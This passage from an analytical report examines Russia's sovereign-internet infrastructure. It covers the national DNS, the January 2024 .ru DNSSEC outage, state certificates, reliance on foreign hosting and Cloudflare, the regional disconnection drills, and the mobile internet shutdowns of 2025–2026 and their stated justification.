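If these explanations are right, one central change can disrupt most of the country's operators at once, which supports Lipov's claim of wide coverage. The errors also show how hard it would be to isolate Russia without disrupting domestic services, because both affected government websites that isolation is supposed to keep running.

The repair in January 2025 also points to a limit on central control. Operators own the cables and routers around each device, and they can physically route traffic around it. In August 2024, after some operators had done this to speed up YouTube, Roskomnadzor reportedly sent a letter demanding that they stop. In March 2023, a St Petersburg court fined the head of one operator's IT department 15,000 rubles for disconnecting TSPU without permission. Repeat offenders can face up to three years in prison.

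## Whether Russian services work without foreign connections

Roskomnadzor could probably block most foreign traffic, but this would count as isolation only if Russian services kept working. A Russian website may depend on foreign companies for its domain name, certificate, hosting, software or the files its pages load, and these fail in different ways and after different delays. Since 2019 the government has built or announced domestic substitutes for several of these services, and the national DNS is the most developed.

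### How the national DNS works

According to the Internet Society's *Russia's National DNS* (2023), the national DNS includes a state-run root server with a government-approved backup copy of the global root, which lists the servers for each domain ending, such as .ru or .com. The state also runs resolvers, which carry out complete lookups for users.

An operator can connect to the system in three ways:

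- It can point its own resolver at the state's root server. To find example.ru, the resolver gets the addresses of the .ru servers from the state and completes the lookup itself.
- It can keep its own resolver but forward customers' queries to a state resolver, which returns the finished answer.
- It can have customers' phones and computers query the state resolver directly.

Knodel (2021), in *Translation of directive to NOGs in Russia*, circulated instructions that Russian operators had received by February 2021. Operators had to either replace the global root servers with the state's or add the state's server to the list. The fine for non-compliance was €5,000, according to an accompanying note. Knodel, then at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, thought that even adding the state's server would make a national shutdown much easier.

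The state gains more control if an operator relies on a state resolver than if it uses only the state's root server. An operator that uses only the root server has a resolver that still gets the address of youtube.com from servers outside the national system, so officials could not delete that one name without substituting their own version of .com. If the operator relies on a state resolver, officials can delete or redirect any single site and see what the operator's customers look up.

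In a cut-off, the national DNS would solve a fairly narrow problem. Russian resolvers could still find the .ru servers, which are in Russia, even if the foreign root servers were unreachable or had dropped .ru. *Runet's Critical Juncture* recounts that Ukraine asked ICANN to remove .ru in 2022, but ICANN did not. A Moscow shop with a .com name would be less safe, because the national DNS's copy of the root only shows where the .com servers are, and an American company runs them. The shop's name would stop working once stored answers expired, unless the state had copied its entry too.

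The system also creates a single point of failure. Without it, thousands of resolvers fetch their data independently from nearly 2,000 copies of the root servers, and hardly anybody notices when one copy breaks. If they all depend on the state's servers, one wrong entry or fault can affect the whole country. An operator that keeps the global servers as a fallback avoids this, but its customers may then still be able to reach domains the state has deleted. The government therefore can't make the system both fully controllable and as robust as the one it replaces.

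The number of people who use the national DNS is uncertain. *Национальная Система Доменных Имен (НСДИ) = National Domain Name System (NSDI)*, by the GitHub user wkrp, reproduces figures that the state's network monitoring centre published in August 2022. Daily users had grown from 800,000 to 1 million in half a year, and the system received about 13 billion queries a day. That is 13,000 daily queries per user, far too many for one person, so many of the "users" are probably operators' resolvers or addresses that many people share. The centre also said that every Russian holder of an AS number had connected to the system, 82% of them directly and 18% through another operator's DNS servers, but events in January 2024 cast doubt on this claim.

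### The .ru failure of January 2024

On the evening of January 30, 2024, domain names ending in .ru stopped working for many people in Russia and abroad, even though Russia's foreign links were intact. Meduza's *The Russian Internet’s domain problems* (2024) lists the search engine Yandex, the social network VKontakte, the online shop Ozon and several major banks among the affected services. The Internet Society's *DNSSEC Failure Causes Massive Website Outages on Russian Internet* (2024) adds Tinkoff Bank, the mobile operator MTS and the marketplaces Avito and Wildberries.

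The fault was in DNSSEC, which uses digital signatures to let resolvers detect forged DNS answers. The organisation that runs .ru signs the domain's data with a private key and publishes a matching public key. If a signature does not match the public key, a resolver that checks signatures rejects the answer, and the user gets an error.

According to the official *Postmortem сбоя в ДВУ .RU 30.01.24* (2024), the .ru engineers replace the signing key four times a year. They publish the new public key a few days early so resolvers around the world already have it when the new signatures appear. They began a routine replacement on January 24 and published the new key on January 26.

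Every key has a key tag, a short number that helps software pick the right key. The old and new keys happened to have the same tag. When the engineers switched keys on January 30, their software signed the .ru data with the old private key but published the new public key next to it, so the signatures could not match.

Because key tags are short, two keys will occasionally share one, and the DNSSEC standard forbids software from treating a tag as unique. On the NANOG mailing list, Töma Gavrichenkov blamed the failure on a breach of that rule, and Mark (2024) replied that any system for storing keys must handle such collisions. The DNS specialist Bortzmeyer (2024) wrote in *RU zone failed ZSK rotation* that the official explanation fitted what outsiders had seen, though some observers had suspected an isolation test.

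Some lookups still worked. Cloudflare's *Q1 2024 Internet disruption summary* (2024) reports that the failure rate for .ru names on its public resolver peaked at 68.4%. In a separate test, Bortzmeyer looked up .ru from probes in many networks and got 79 server failures, 66 correct answers and 13 replies that the name did not exist. The correct answers probably came from resolvers that did not check signatures or had stored an earlier answer.

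According to the post-mortem, the failure lasted from 18:28 to 21:00 Moscow time, about two and a half hours. Phil Kulin's timeline, which Woodcock (2024) forwarded to the NANOG list in *ru tld down?*, shows the first completely good answer at 22:07, after three hours and forty minutes. The official figure ends when the engineers restored the old file and keys, but the corrected data then had to spread.

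Russian officials used the episode to promote the national DNS. The Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ's *DNSSEC Software Imperfection Became Reason of Runet Failure* says that customers of providers connected to the national DNS hardly noticed the failure. The centre, which manages the .ru registry, and Roskomnadzor recommended that others switch to the national DNS.

The post-mortem only partly supports this. The national DNS resolvers checked signatures until 19:29, when their engineers began to turn the check off. For the first hour, their users should therefore have had the same trouble as everyone else, except when a resolver already had the answer stored. At 21:15, TASS's *Internet access for National DNS users restored* (2024) cited Roskomnadzor as saying that access problems for users of the national DNS "were solved", so those users had evidently been affected.

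The national DNS worked better after 19:29, but only because its engineers had disabled a security check, which any operator could have done on its own resolver. The check stayed off until 01:07, so for more than five hours the state's resolvers would have accepted forged answers for .ru domains. The domestic copy of the root made no difference because the bad data was in .ru itself.

According to Human Rights Watch, Roskomnadzor said in May 2024 that the national DNS would in future connect users to websites even when DNSSEC was not working properly. This would keep sites available during another mistake like January's. It would also make it easier to forge DNS responses during a cyberattack, one of the situations in which the state might want to isolate the country.

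The Coordination Center also admitted that some providers could not switch to the national DNS that evening, even after the state's radio frequency centre had sent them instructions, and that they recovered only when .ru did. If they had all been connected since 2022, as the monitoring centre said, they should have had little to switch. Perhaps they had registered a connection without ever routing customers' queries through it. The emergency procedure failed at some operators the only time outsiders could see the result.

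### The removal of YouTube in February 2026

Officials have also blocked foreign sites by deleting their entries from the national DNS. In February 2026 the monitoring project Na Svyazi checked 50 websites and found that 13 had no entry, according to The Insider's *Russia uses new website blocking method*. The missing sites included YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, two WhatsApp domains and news sites such as Deutsche Welle. Officials had deleted single names before, as when they blocked Discord and Signal in 2024, but nobody had recorded a mass deletion. Na Svyazi attributed it to a deliberate decision by Roskomnadzor.

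*YouTube, WhatsApp blocked in Russia* (Strelnikov, 2026) was too sweeping in reporting that a user's router could no longer find YouTube's address without a VPN (a service that sends traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere). Other DNS servers, including Russian ones, still returned the address. Meduza concluded that it remains unclear how operators use the national DNS in practice.

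Complaints rose only modestly after the sudden deletion of YouTube from the national DNS. This may be because many operators use only the root copy or keep the state's resolvers in reserve. But Roskomnadzor had already been slowing YouTube for a year and a half, and many of the people still watching it were probably using VPNs. These usually bypass the operator's resolver, so their users would not have noticed the deletion. The complaint figures therefore understate how many operators follow the national DNS, perhaps by a lot.

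### State certificates

After the invasion of Ukraine, some foreign issuers stopped providing certificates to Russian websites in order to comply with sanctions. The government responded by setting up its own issuer, the National Certifying Center, under the digital development ministry.

The Russian state issues its own certificates, but Human Rights Watch found that the only commonly used browsers that trusted them were Yandex and Atom, both Russian. People who use Chrome, Safari or Firefox have to install the state's certificate by hand. In March 2022, officials recommended that Russians use only Yandex's browser to be sure of reaching government sites. By February 2023, customers paying for services online through Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, were seeing requests to install the state certificate. The defence ministry's site works only with a Russian certificate. The Duma and FSB sites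 don't need one because they don't encrypt connections.

Few other sites have switched. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues, 2025) found that Russian issuers supplied 0.24% of the certificates on popular Russian sites in February 2025. The figure for China was 23.2%. The true Russian share may be higher, because the study took its list of sites from Chrome's usage data and dropped any whose certificate it could not retrieve, which may have excluded some sites with state certificates.

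A cut-off would therefore leave most Russian sites with certificates that they could not renew. About 64% of the certificates that Azevedo and colleagues found across Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa were valid for roughly 90 days. If Russian sites with such certificates normally renew them 30 days before they expire, each certificate would have between 30 and 90 days left on the day of the cut-off. None of these sites would show warnings in the first month. If the renewal dates were evenly spread, half of the sites would show warnings by day 60 and all of them by day 90.

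The state could use the first month to issue replacement certificates, but site owners would have to install them, and tens of millions of people would have to change browsers or settings. Some would have good reason to hesitate, since a state that controls a trusted certificate issuer can impersonate websites and read encrypted traffic. Kazakhstan introduced a national certificate in 2015 that made this possible. Yandex told Human Rights Watch that its browser accepts state certificates only for domains in a public log, where outsiders can look for fraudulent certificates.

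### Route validation

Networks increasingly protect BGP by checking announcements against signed records. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a record naming the AS allowed to announce the block, and other networks reject announcements that conflict with the record. The records for Russian addresses rely on certificates from the RIPE NCC, the regional internet registry based in Amsterdam.

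Someone who gained control of the RIPE registry could in principle disrupt Russian networks by publishing false records for their addresses. On January 3, 2024, an intruder did this to the Spanish operator Orange España after logging into its RIPE account with a leaked password. The false records made thousands of the operator's genuine routes appear invalid, so carriers that check the records dropped them, and Cloudflare saw reduced traffic from the operator for three hours.

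In November 2024, the Russian authorities announced plans for their own system to validate the origin of internet routes. Human Rights Watch warns that the system would let them keep traffic on paths inside the country. But origin validation only checks which networks may announce an address and doesn't choose the path traffic takes, so the rerouting powers in the 2019 law are the bigger concern.

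If Russia only lost contact with the foreign records, little would break at first. Networks normally accept routes that have no record, so domestic traffic would continue with less protection against mistakes and hijacking. This is probably the least urgent of the foreign dependencies for a short isolation.

### Hosting and the Cloudflare disruptions

The war prompted some owners to move their websites to other servers, but not all in the same direction. *Assessing Network Operator Actions to Enhance Digital Sovereignty and Strengthen Network Resilience* (Haq, Abhishta and colleagues, 2023) compared where websites were hosted in February 2021 and February 2023. Of about 200,000 domains hosted entirely in Russia, Ukraine and three neighbouring countries in 2021, about 70% stayed in that region and about 25% moved out. Most domains hosted in the region used servers in Russia. The figures include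 domains with foreign owners and cover newer generic endings, not .ru. The paper also describes an earlier study of Russian domains, which found that some owners were moving their hosting to Russia while Western providers were dropping Russian customers.

Foreign companies still provide infrastructure to millions of website owners in Russia, according to Human Rights Watch. Since February 2024 Roskomnadzor has been able to ban hosting companies that do not register with it, and in December 2024 it threatened to block eight of them, including Amazon Web Services, GoDaddy and the German company Hetzner.

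A site with its own server in Moscow may still depend on Cloudflare. The owner typically lets Cloudflare answer DNS queries for the site's name, and visitors then connect to Cloudflare's servers, which fetch the page from Moscow. If Cloudflare becomes unreachable, visitors cannot open the site even though its server is working.

Roskomnadzor has tested this dependence several times, apparently unintentionally. On November 5, 2024, Russians began reporting that thousands of sites had stopped loading. The sites used a Cloudflare feature that hides which website a visitor is opening. Two days later, Roskomnadzor's network centre said the TSPU were blocking the feature and urged Russians to stop using Cloudflare.

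Many site owners evidently did not follow this advice. On March 20, 2025, people in numerous regions lost access to popular sites, both Russian and foreign, that used Cloudflare's addresses. Russian monitoring groups said the blocking also affected services from Amazon and Fastly, another American content delivery company. Researchers attributed the disruption to centralised blocking, while Roskomnadzor blamed Russian services' reliance on foreign servers. On either explanation, well-known Russian sites went down because an American company's servers could not be reached, more than five years after the sovereign internet law took effect.

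It is unclear how long individual Russian sites were down in March. The slowdown of Cloudflare that began on June 9, 2025, lasted longer and was still going on when the company described it on June 26.

These disruptions were milder than isolation, which would remove every foreign provider at once. Website owners who had lost only Cloudflare could still rent capacity from another foreign company, download software from abroad and renew their certificates.

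A company can also have servers in Russia without being able to serve Russians on its own. Google placed caches, servers that store popular videos, in the networks of Rostelecom, MTS and other operators. Roskomnadzor made these caches much less useful when it slowed YouTube in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that viewers used VPNs in response to watch from YouTube's servers abroad, and notes that total web traffic in Russia almost tripled that year. The extra traffic suggests that Russian video sites had not replaced YouTube for many people. If Russia were cut off from the global internet, VPNs to foreign servers would stop working too.

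### Software and payments

The Atlantic Council describes the removal of Western hardware and software from Russia's internet infrastructure as part of a deeper isolation than many other countries have pursued. But according to EastMojo's *Kremlin tightens control over Russians’ online lives* (2022), the Moscow centre that manages national traffic needed Chinese and American hardware and software because no Russian equivalents existed.

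Installed software can still run when its update server is unreachable. Programs that run in a foreign cloud would fail immediately, and those that check their licence online might fail within days or weeks. Most phone apps, including Russian ones, come from Apple's or Google's store and rely on those companies' servers for notifications. Security would also get worse during a longer isolation. Russia could copy existing updates in advance, but not fixes for flaws found later, and attackers with access to networks inside the country could exploit those flaws.

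Payments are better protected because Russia built its own card-processing system after the sanctions of 2014. Cards from Russian banks kept working inside the country when Visa and Mastercard left in March 2022. But an online payment also needs the shop's site, the bank's site and their certificates. In January 2024, the .ru failure took several banks' websites offline, although the card system had no fault.

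### Official claims and doubts

In February 2021 Medvedev announced that Russia had the technical means to control traffic on its national internet. *The Future of Russia's Sovereign Internet* (2021), published by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, called this the final stage of the project. PISM nevertheless doubted that Russia would ever disconnect permanently, because Russian businesses relied on foreign software and markets. Medvedev's claim was also only about traffic, and a government can control all traffic in the country without having replacements for foreign certificates.

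A year later, the government turned out to be less prepared than this had suggested. According to CEPA's *Putin Wakes Up to the Danger of a Free Internet*, cyberattacks took Putin's website offline after the invasion, and Andrei Chernenko, a deputy digital development minister, urgently ordered federal agencies to switch to Russian servers. The order would have been unnecessary if the agencies had already switched. That same month, Epifanova told Fortune (2022) that she did not think Russia was ready to rely exclusively on its own DNS. The system was supposed to be fully running by the start of 2021, but she believed it had missed that deadline and probably still wasn't fully running in 2022, despite the tests.

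In September 2022 a representative of the FSB's computer incident centre said that the state had seriously considered cutting Runet off because of the wave of cyberattacks that followed the invasion of Ukraine. This doesn't show that isolation would have worked. Officials may have held back because it would have harmed Russian services more than the attacks did, or because the attacks were manageable.

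The Internet Society's *Russia’s ‘Sovereign Internet’ Law* (2023) argues, as Epifanova does, that centralised management makes the network less resilient. This is consistent with the .ru failure and the Cloudflare disruptions, which both began inside Russia. The paper also says that the threats cited to justify the law have not materialised. That claim is too strong because, although nobody has cut Russia off, some foreign carriers and certificate issuers withdrew after the invasion.

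Human Rights Watch concluded in 2025 that the state "might not have fully achieved" the law's stated purpose, which seems right, if a little generous. If Russia disconnected for a few hours, large Russian sites with .ru names, Russian servers and no foreign delivery network would probably keep working, but many smaller sites would fail at once or load with parts missing. After a month of disconnection, certificates would start to expire faster than the state could plausibly replace them, unless it had prepared the public beforehand. Measurements from 2025 suggest that it had not, and the deletions of February 2026 left it unclear how many operators the national DNS actually serves. Rodeheffer notes that by early 2026 Russians were complaining widely about unreliable connections even with the foreign links in place.

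Large Russian services can also fail without foreign connections. During a regional drill in December 2024, some users could not order a taxi through Yandex.

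## The December 2024 regional disconnection

A drill that stopped taxi orders began at 16:00 on Friday, December 6, 2024, in the North Caucasus, on Russia's southern border. For about a day, people in the republic of Dagestan, and apparently in neighbouring Chechnya and Ingushetia, lost access to much of the foreign internet. The drill left better evidence than any other conducted on live users, so it can serve as a field trial of isolation, although Roskomnadzor has not published the results.

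### The warning and the cut

On November 13, Russia's central bank wrote to financial institutions about a planned disconnection drill, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Ramps Up Internet Censorship*. Meduza's *Russia's federal censorship agency plans 'routine' tests disconnecting the Russian Internet* (2024) reported from the letter that Roskomnadzor intended to disable access to the foreign part of the internet "in certain regions" in December. The public knew of the plan only because a journalist, Dmitry Kolezev, published the letter's text. Ukrainian News Agency (2024) noted that the choice of regions was still unknown. Roskomnadzor told the newspaper Kommersant that such exercises were routine and did not affect regular users.

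Customers learned of the drill from their operators on the day. Ellco, which serves Dagestan, told subscribers that Roskomnadzor was practising "scenarios for disconnecting access to the foreign segment of the Internet". It said the exercise had restricted some sites and services from 16:00 and that the connection might return by 16:00 on Saturday. Ellco also said it could not influence the situation, according to www1.ru's *Roskomnadzor disconnected part of Russia from the foreign Internet in test mode* (2024), which printed the notice. Several other operators posted similar announcements. Human Rights Watch says the state runs these tests directly through TSPU, and that operators have no control over them or insight into them.

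The evidence is strongest for Dagestan, where Roskomnadzor confirmed the test, according to Tom's Guide's *Russia disrupts internet connection across several regions*. For Chechnya and Ingushetia, the evidence consists of residents' complaints and reporting by the Dagestani newspaper Chernovik, which New Dosh's *The regions of the North Caucasus Federal District tested blocking the foreign* relays. These accounts agree, and there is no particular reason to doubt them.

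### What stopped working

Users lost access to YouTube, Google, WhatsApp, Telegram and some services of the Russian company Yandex, according to The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test ‘sovereign internet’* (2024). Most VPNs also failed.

Some of these services were already restricted before the drill. Roskomnadzor had been slowing YouTube since July. On October 10, people in the three republics and the neighbouring Stavropol territory reported that Telegram no longer worked. The head of one Dagestani internet provider advised customers to use a VPN to reach it, while Dagestan's digital ministry insisted there were no problems with communications. The ministry's head admitted the block only in March 2025, citing the October 2023 riots at Makhachkala airport as the reason, according to Caucasian Knot's *Telegram blocking announcement surprises residents of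 Dagestan and Chechnya*. For YouTube and Telegram, the drill therefore mainly removed the option of using a VPN.

The failure of the VPNs is more informative than the list of missing apps. Roskomnadzor ordinarily blocks VPNs by recognising their traffic, so VPN companies disguise it. The disguise doesn't help if the TSPU discards everything addressed to a foreign server. A few VPNs apparently kept working, possibly because they used servers inside Russia. Someone in Makhachkala could have connected to a server in Moscow, which Roskomnadzor had not cut off, and reached the rest of the world from there.

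Alternatively, the filters may have blocked only a long list of foreign services, which would fit Ellco's phrase "some sites and services". To settle the question, someone in the region would have had to try a random sample of foreign addresses, including some too obscure for officials to have listed.

The failed taxi orders are harder to explain than the loss of YouTube. Yandex's main servers were presumably outside the region and kept their own foreign connections. Probably either a filter wrongly treated a Yandex address as foreign or the phones needed something from abroad. For example, if the driver's app relied on Google's servers for notifications, the driver might never have seen the order.

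For the same reason, a regional drill is an easier test than national isolation. If a customer in Makhachkala had opened the Moscow shop's website during the drill, the images from the foreign delivery network would have been missing, but the shop's server could still have renewed its certificate, downloaded updates and contacted foreign companies. It could do none of this in a national cut-off. The drill could show what users' devices need from abroad but very little about what Russian servers need, so a service that kept working in Dagestan might still fail if the whole country were isolated.

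Roskomnadzor told the news agency Interfax that specialists had assessed replacement infrastructure and identified systems that rely on foreign networks, according to Xataka On's *Russia Has a New, Digital Iron Curtain*. The taxi failure was useful for identifying such systems. The regulator said the drill was also meant to confirm that "key foreign and Russian services" would stay available during deliberate outside interference. It did not name these services, so outsiders cannot tell whether the drill met this aim, though it evidently did not if they included Google and WhatsApp.

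### Outside measurements

The monitoring group NetBlocks recorded a disruption of about 24 hours in Dagestan, which matches Ellco's notice. TechRadar's *Russia disconnects several regions from the global internet* (2024) reports that access was restored late on Saturday. Xataka On wrote that connections returned after several hours, which cannot be right for Dagestan as a whole.

NetBlocks' announcement covers only Dagestan and gives the duration but no figure for how far connectivity fell. Remote measurements also cannot easily distinguish isolation from a shutdown, as in Iran. The evidence that domestic traffic continued is indirect. The press reports list only some Yandex services as unavailable, which implies that others worked.

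### Why one region is hard to isolate

German Klimenko, who chairs a fund for developing the digital economy, said in March 2025 that regional blocking was very easy with TSPU. That may well be true of sending the order, but keeping the effects within one region is harder because operators do not build their networks along regional borders.

A region's lines to the rest of Russia usually carry domestic and foreign traffic together, so cutting them would stop both. Instead, the TSPU has to sort packets by address, and only for customers in the chosen region.

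A regional cut can affect people outside the target region and miss some people inside it. Suppose a mobile operator serves both Dagestan and Stavropol through one hub in Stavropol, with a single set of TSPU devices. If Roskomnadzor applies the new rule to everyone behind those devices, people in Stavropol lose foreign sites as well. Roskomnadzor could apply the rule only to addresses that belong to customers in Dagestan, but the operator may assign addresses in both places from one pool. A customer in Dagestan whose connection runs through another hub, say in Rostov, keeps full access.

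Human Rights Watch warns of the first problem, which may have already occurred. In October 2024, the Telegram block reached Stavropol, although the officials who later admitted to the block named only Dagestan and Chechnya. On December 6, complaints on a Russian outage-tracking site rose 26-fold in a day, according to www1.ru. More than 60% came from Dagestan, but people in Moscow, Krasnodar and Volgograd also reported poor connections.

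The complaints are weak evidence of spillover. Moscow has so many internet users that some will have a fault on any day. And if the tracking site locates visitors by their internet addresses, it could list a customer in Dagestan under Krasnodar because the operator registered the address there. But if complaints from Krasnodar started at 16:00 on Friday and stopped a day later, the drill probably caused them.

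### The choice of the North Caucasus

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group quoted by The Record, thinks Roskomnadzor chose Muslim-majority regions with a recent history of instability so that it could cut them off from services like Telegram during unrest. The Dagestani newspaper Novoye Delo had already suggested that the federal authorities might test a Chinese-style system in the North Caucasus.

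This is plausible. A foreign power that wanted to disconnect Russia would not disconnect Dagestan alone, so the ability to isolate one region does little for the law's official purpose, but it would be very useful during a local protest. The months-long Telegram block shows that law enforcement agencies wanted this kind of control there. However, engineers also have an ordinary reason to start a risky trial in a small area far from the ministries and bank headquarters in Moscow. The choice of regions alone cannot show which reason mattered more.

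### The July 2023 drill

Seventeen months earlier, Roskomnadzor had apparently tried a shorter and much wider disconnection. On July 5, 2023, RBC reported, citing telecommunications sources, that the authorities had switched off the "international Internet" at some point overnight. According to *Russia briefly turned off ‘international’ internet*, a summary by the Russian state broadcaster RT, a Roskomnadzor representative confirmed the exercise and called it successful, but would not explain its purpose.

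Bailey, Mappes and colleagues (2023), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 7, 2023*, concluded that Russia had disconnected from the global internet "at least partially". Users reportedly lost Google and Wikipedia but kept services hosted in Russia. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, put the disruptions between 2 and 4 a.m. on July 5, according to Science Times (2023). The Strategist's *Putin's quest to disconnect Russia from the global internet* (2023) dates the drill to July 2, but the RT article it relies on says the cut came between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the night of July 4 is the better date.

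The evidence of a real disconnection is stronger than it was in 2021, because Roskomnadzor confirmed the exercise and users noticed disruption. But it doesn't show that the whole country went offline. Roskomnadzor could have made Google and Wikipedia inaccessible by blocking a few large foreign services. IODA's archive could help determine which happened.

The claim of success is also doubtful. The websites or services of Russian Railways and the federal agricultural watchdog went down, and the mobile operators MegaFon and Beeline reported outages. Krapiva, in Scientific American's *Russia Is Trying to Leave the Internet and Build Its Own*, took the railway failure as a sign that something had not gone to plan. She may be right, but Bailey and colleagues say only that the test "likely" caused the government outages, and a cyberattack or an ordinary fault would have looked the same to passengers.

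The July 2023 and December 2024 tests were run on networks that people were using. One telecommunications executive told RBC that the drill resembled testing a bulletproof vest by putting it on a mannequin and shooting at it, but that comparison suits a test bench, where no users are affected.

### How many drills there have been

Human Rights Watch counted at least seven drills but did not list them. In November 2024, Meduza counted at least three, in 2019, 2021 and 2023. The December 2024 disconnection in the North Caucasus brings the number with known dates to four.

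| Drill | Who was exposed | Who controlled it | Warning to the public | What officials released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 (main day December 23) | Selected network segments and test benches | Communications ministry, with other agencies | Date and general purpose, four days ahead | General remarks; some interception figures reached the press |
| June 15 to July 15, 2021 | No ordinary users, as far as is known | Unclear; seven large operators took part | None known | A general statement of purpose |
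| Night of July 4–5, 2023 | Apparently users on several large networks | Roskomnadzor | None known | A statement that it succeeded |
| December 6–7, 2024 | The public in Dagestan and apparently two other republics | Roskomnadzor, through TSPU | Leaked letter without the regions; operators' notices on the day | General aims |

The drills moved from test equipment to the public as Roskomnadzor gained the means to run them itself. In 2019 it would have needed the operators to cut off their customers, but by December 2024 the operators could not stop the disconnection and were apologising for it.

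The other drills that Human Rights Watch mentions are hard to identify and may include small technical exercises. Meduza mentions that people also linked several outages in early 2024 to drills, but the .ru failure in January and the messenger disruption in February probably had other causes. TechRadar refers without details to similar tests in July, probably those of July 2023.

There is no well-known isolation drill from 2025 or 2026, but that is weak evidence that none took place. Roskomnadzor said in 2024 that it holds the drills annually, yet 2022 has no well-documented drill either. The agency could have met the legal requirement with tests that outsiders didn't notice.

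### The missing schedules

The confusion over the count would largely disappear if the authorities published the annual schedules that the law requires. Human Rights Watch says users get no warning of when a drill will happen or which services it may affect.

The central bank's letter gave financial companies, which run some of the most important systems, more than three weeks to prepare. The people left without warning were mostly ordinary users, who could have used the time to save a map or arrange another way to reach relatives. There is a case for some secrecy, because companies that know the hour can prepare a temporary fix that hides the dependency the drill should expose, and attackers can plan around the date. But ordinary users had the least to hide.

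If the date and place had been published in advance, researchers could also have set up test devices in Dagestan and recorded which foreign and domestic services failed.

The government can give notice of internet restrictions when it chooses to. In October 2026, the digital development ministry gave a day's notice of mobile internet restrictions in central Moscow because of two international summits. It gave the dates and said that voice calls, Wi-Fi and whitelisted sites would keep working (Antoniuk, 2026, *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits*). Before the December 2024 drill, people in Dagestan had only Roskomnadzor's assurance that regular users would not be affected.

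## What real shutdowns have cost

Organisers planned the first drills so that users would notice nothing, so the drills provide almost no evidence of what losing the internet costs. The mobile internet shutdowns that the Russian authorities have imposed since May 2025 provide better evidence, but they are only a rough guide to the costs of isolating the Russian internet. Their official purpose is to hinder Ukrainian drones and protect public events. They cut phones off from most Russian services as well as foreign ones, while home connections usually keep working. Under isolation, a shop's card terminal could still reach its Russian bank, but an office with a wired connection would lose its foreign software.

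### Counting the shutdowns

The monitoring project Na Svyazi recorded 10 shutdowns from January to April 2025 and 69 in May, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). On July 1 the project announced 655 for June (The New Times, *Runet broke the world record for the number of mobile internet shutdowns*, 2025). A month later it had raised the June figure to 662 and counted 2,099 for July (Meduza, *Russia saw record 2,099 mobile Internet shutdowns in July, researchers say*, 2025). Goble's *Mobile Internet Switched Off across Russia Almost 12,000 Times in 2025* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at about 11,900. In September 2026, Russian Election Monitor's *Internet Down, Voting On* (2026) put the rate since mid-2025 at around 2,000 a month.

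Na Svyazi collects complaints from users and checks them with technical tools. It seems to count roughly one shutdown per region per day. In March, The Moscow Times (2026) cited Na Svyazi's estimate that an average of 63 regions had restrictions each day, which makes 1,890 in a thirty-day month. If that is how the count works, a region that stays offline for a month adds about 30 to the total. Russia has fewer than 90 regions, which limits how high the total can go, so it could stay at 2,000 a month even while shutdowns get longer. The count also doesn't reflect the size of a shutdown. Most are partial and may affect one part of a city, but Krasnoyarsk territory lost mobile internet completely for several days.

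Shutdowns in Russia clearly multiplied in the summer of 2025, but news outlets relied on an unsound comparison when they called it a world record. They compared that summer's count with Access Now's 2024 total of 296 shutdowns worldwide, 13 of them in Russia. Access Now counts a shutdown only if there is evidence that a government ordered it. FREE Network also says that people who lose their connection often cannot report it at the time, which affects any count based on complaints.

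The VPN company Amnezia recorded far fewer shutdowns, with 80 incidents in 36 regions between September 15 and October 20, 2026, according to *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026). At 2,000 a month, Na Svyazi would have recorded about 2,400 in that period, thirty times as many. Amnezia (2026) looks for a combination of signs, such as a drop in speed that lasts more than an hour and affects several operators and regions, which excludes many short or local shutdowns. Amnezia also sells a way around the restrictions, and it measures its own customers' connections, so a new block on its VPN could look like a shutdown.

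The network-monitoring company Vigo measures how much of people's mobile use is restricted, which is probably a better guide to the burden. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) reports Vigo's results for July 2026, from an analysis of about a billion mobile sessions. Only 30.5% of sessions in the Central Federal District, which includes Moscow, ran without restrictions. The share was about 49% in the capital and its surrounding region, and about 12% in Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod, which border Ukraine. In Bryansk it had fallen by 70.6 percentage points in six months. At that level, restricted access has become normal, so counting separate shutdowns makes little sense.

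### Moscow in 2026

Regions far from the capital had experienced shutdowns for most of a year before central Moscow had a long one. On March 5, 2026, people in the centre and south of the city began losing mobile internet, and some lost the cellular network altogether. Access sometimes varied from street to street. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that access returned on March 24. But Antoniuk says the disruption in central Moscow lasted nearly a week, perhaps counting only its worst phase. St Petersburg's restrictions began on March 9.

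The operators Beeline, MegaFon and T2 blamed "external restrictions". Industry sources told Kommersant that the authorities had instructed operators to limit mobile internet in parts of the city. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, said the measures were lawful and would last as long as citizens' safety required.

In June, the Telegram channel Baza reported new shutdowns in Moscow, and operators told customers that services outside the whitelist were unavailable. The technology news site CNews reported that the digital development ministry denied a shutdown was under way.

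The ministry was more open about the restrictions of October 27 to 29, which covered the area inside the Third Ring Road, a motorway around central Moscow. The city was hosting a summit of gas-exporting countries and then a Russia–Africa summit. Restrictions could begin at 11:30 on the first two days and at 9:30 on the third. Soon after 11:30 on October 27, residents measured speeds about 17 times slower than usual, according to the security news site SecurityLab.

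Outages can have causes other than a shutdown. On November 23, people in Moscow and St Petersburg reported trouble with mobile and home internet, and Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) gave the cause as unknown. A fault in the TSPU, like those of 2024 and 2025, could look much like a shutdown to users.

### The case for the shutdowns

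Officials justify the shutdowns by saying that Ukrainian drones use mobile phone masts to navigate. Ukraine did use drones guided over mobile internet to strike strategic air bases across Russia in Operation Spider's Web in June 2025. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going dark*, which is otherwise very critical of the shutdowns, accepts that cutting mobile internet can push a drone off course and disrupt the video it sends to its operator. But it adds that many drones can fly autonomously or communicate in other ways.

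Russia's mobile internet shutdowns have often not coincided with drone attacks. From May 1 to June 18, 2025, Russia had at least 263 confirmed drone attacks and 200 mobile internet shutdowns, but 26 of the regions with shutdowns had no confirmed attacks, according to The Insider's *Russia shut down mobile internet 200 times in May and June*. Russian Election Monitor cites a later finding that only about 40% of initial shutdowns coincided with an attack.

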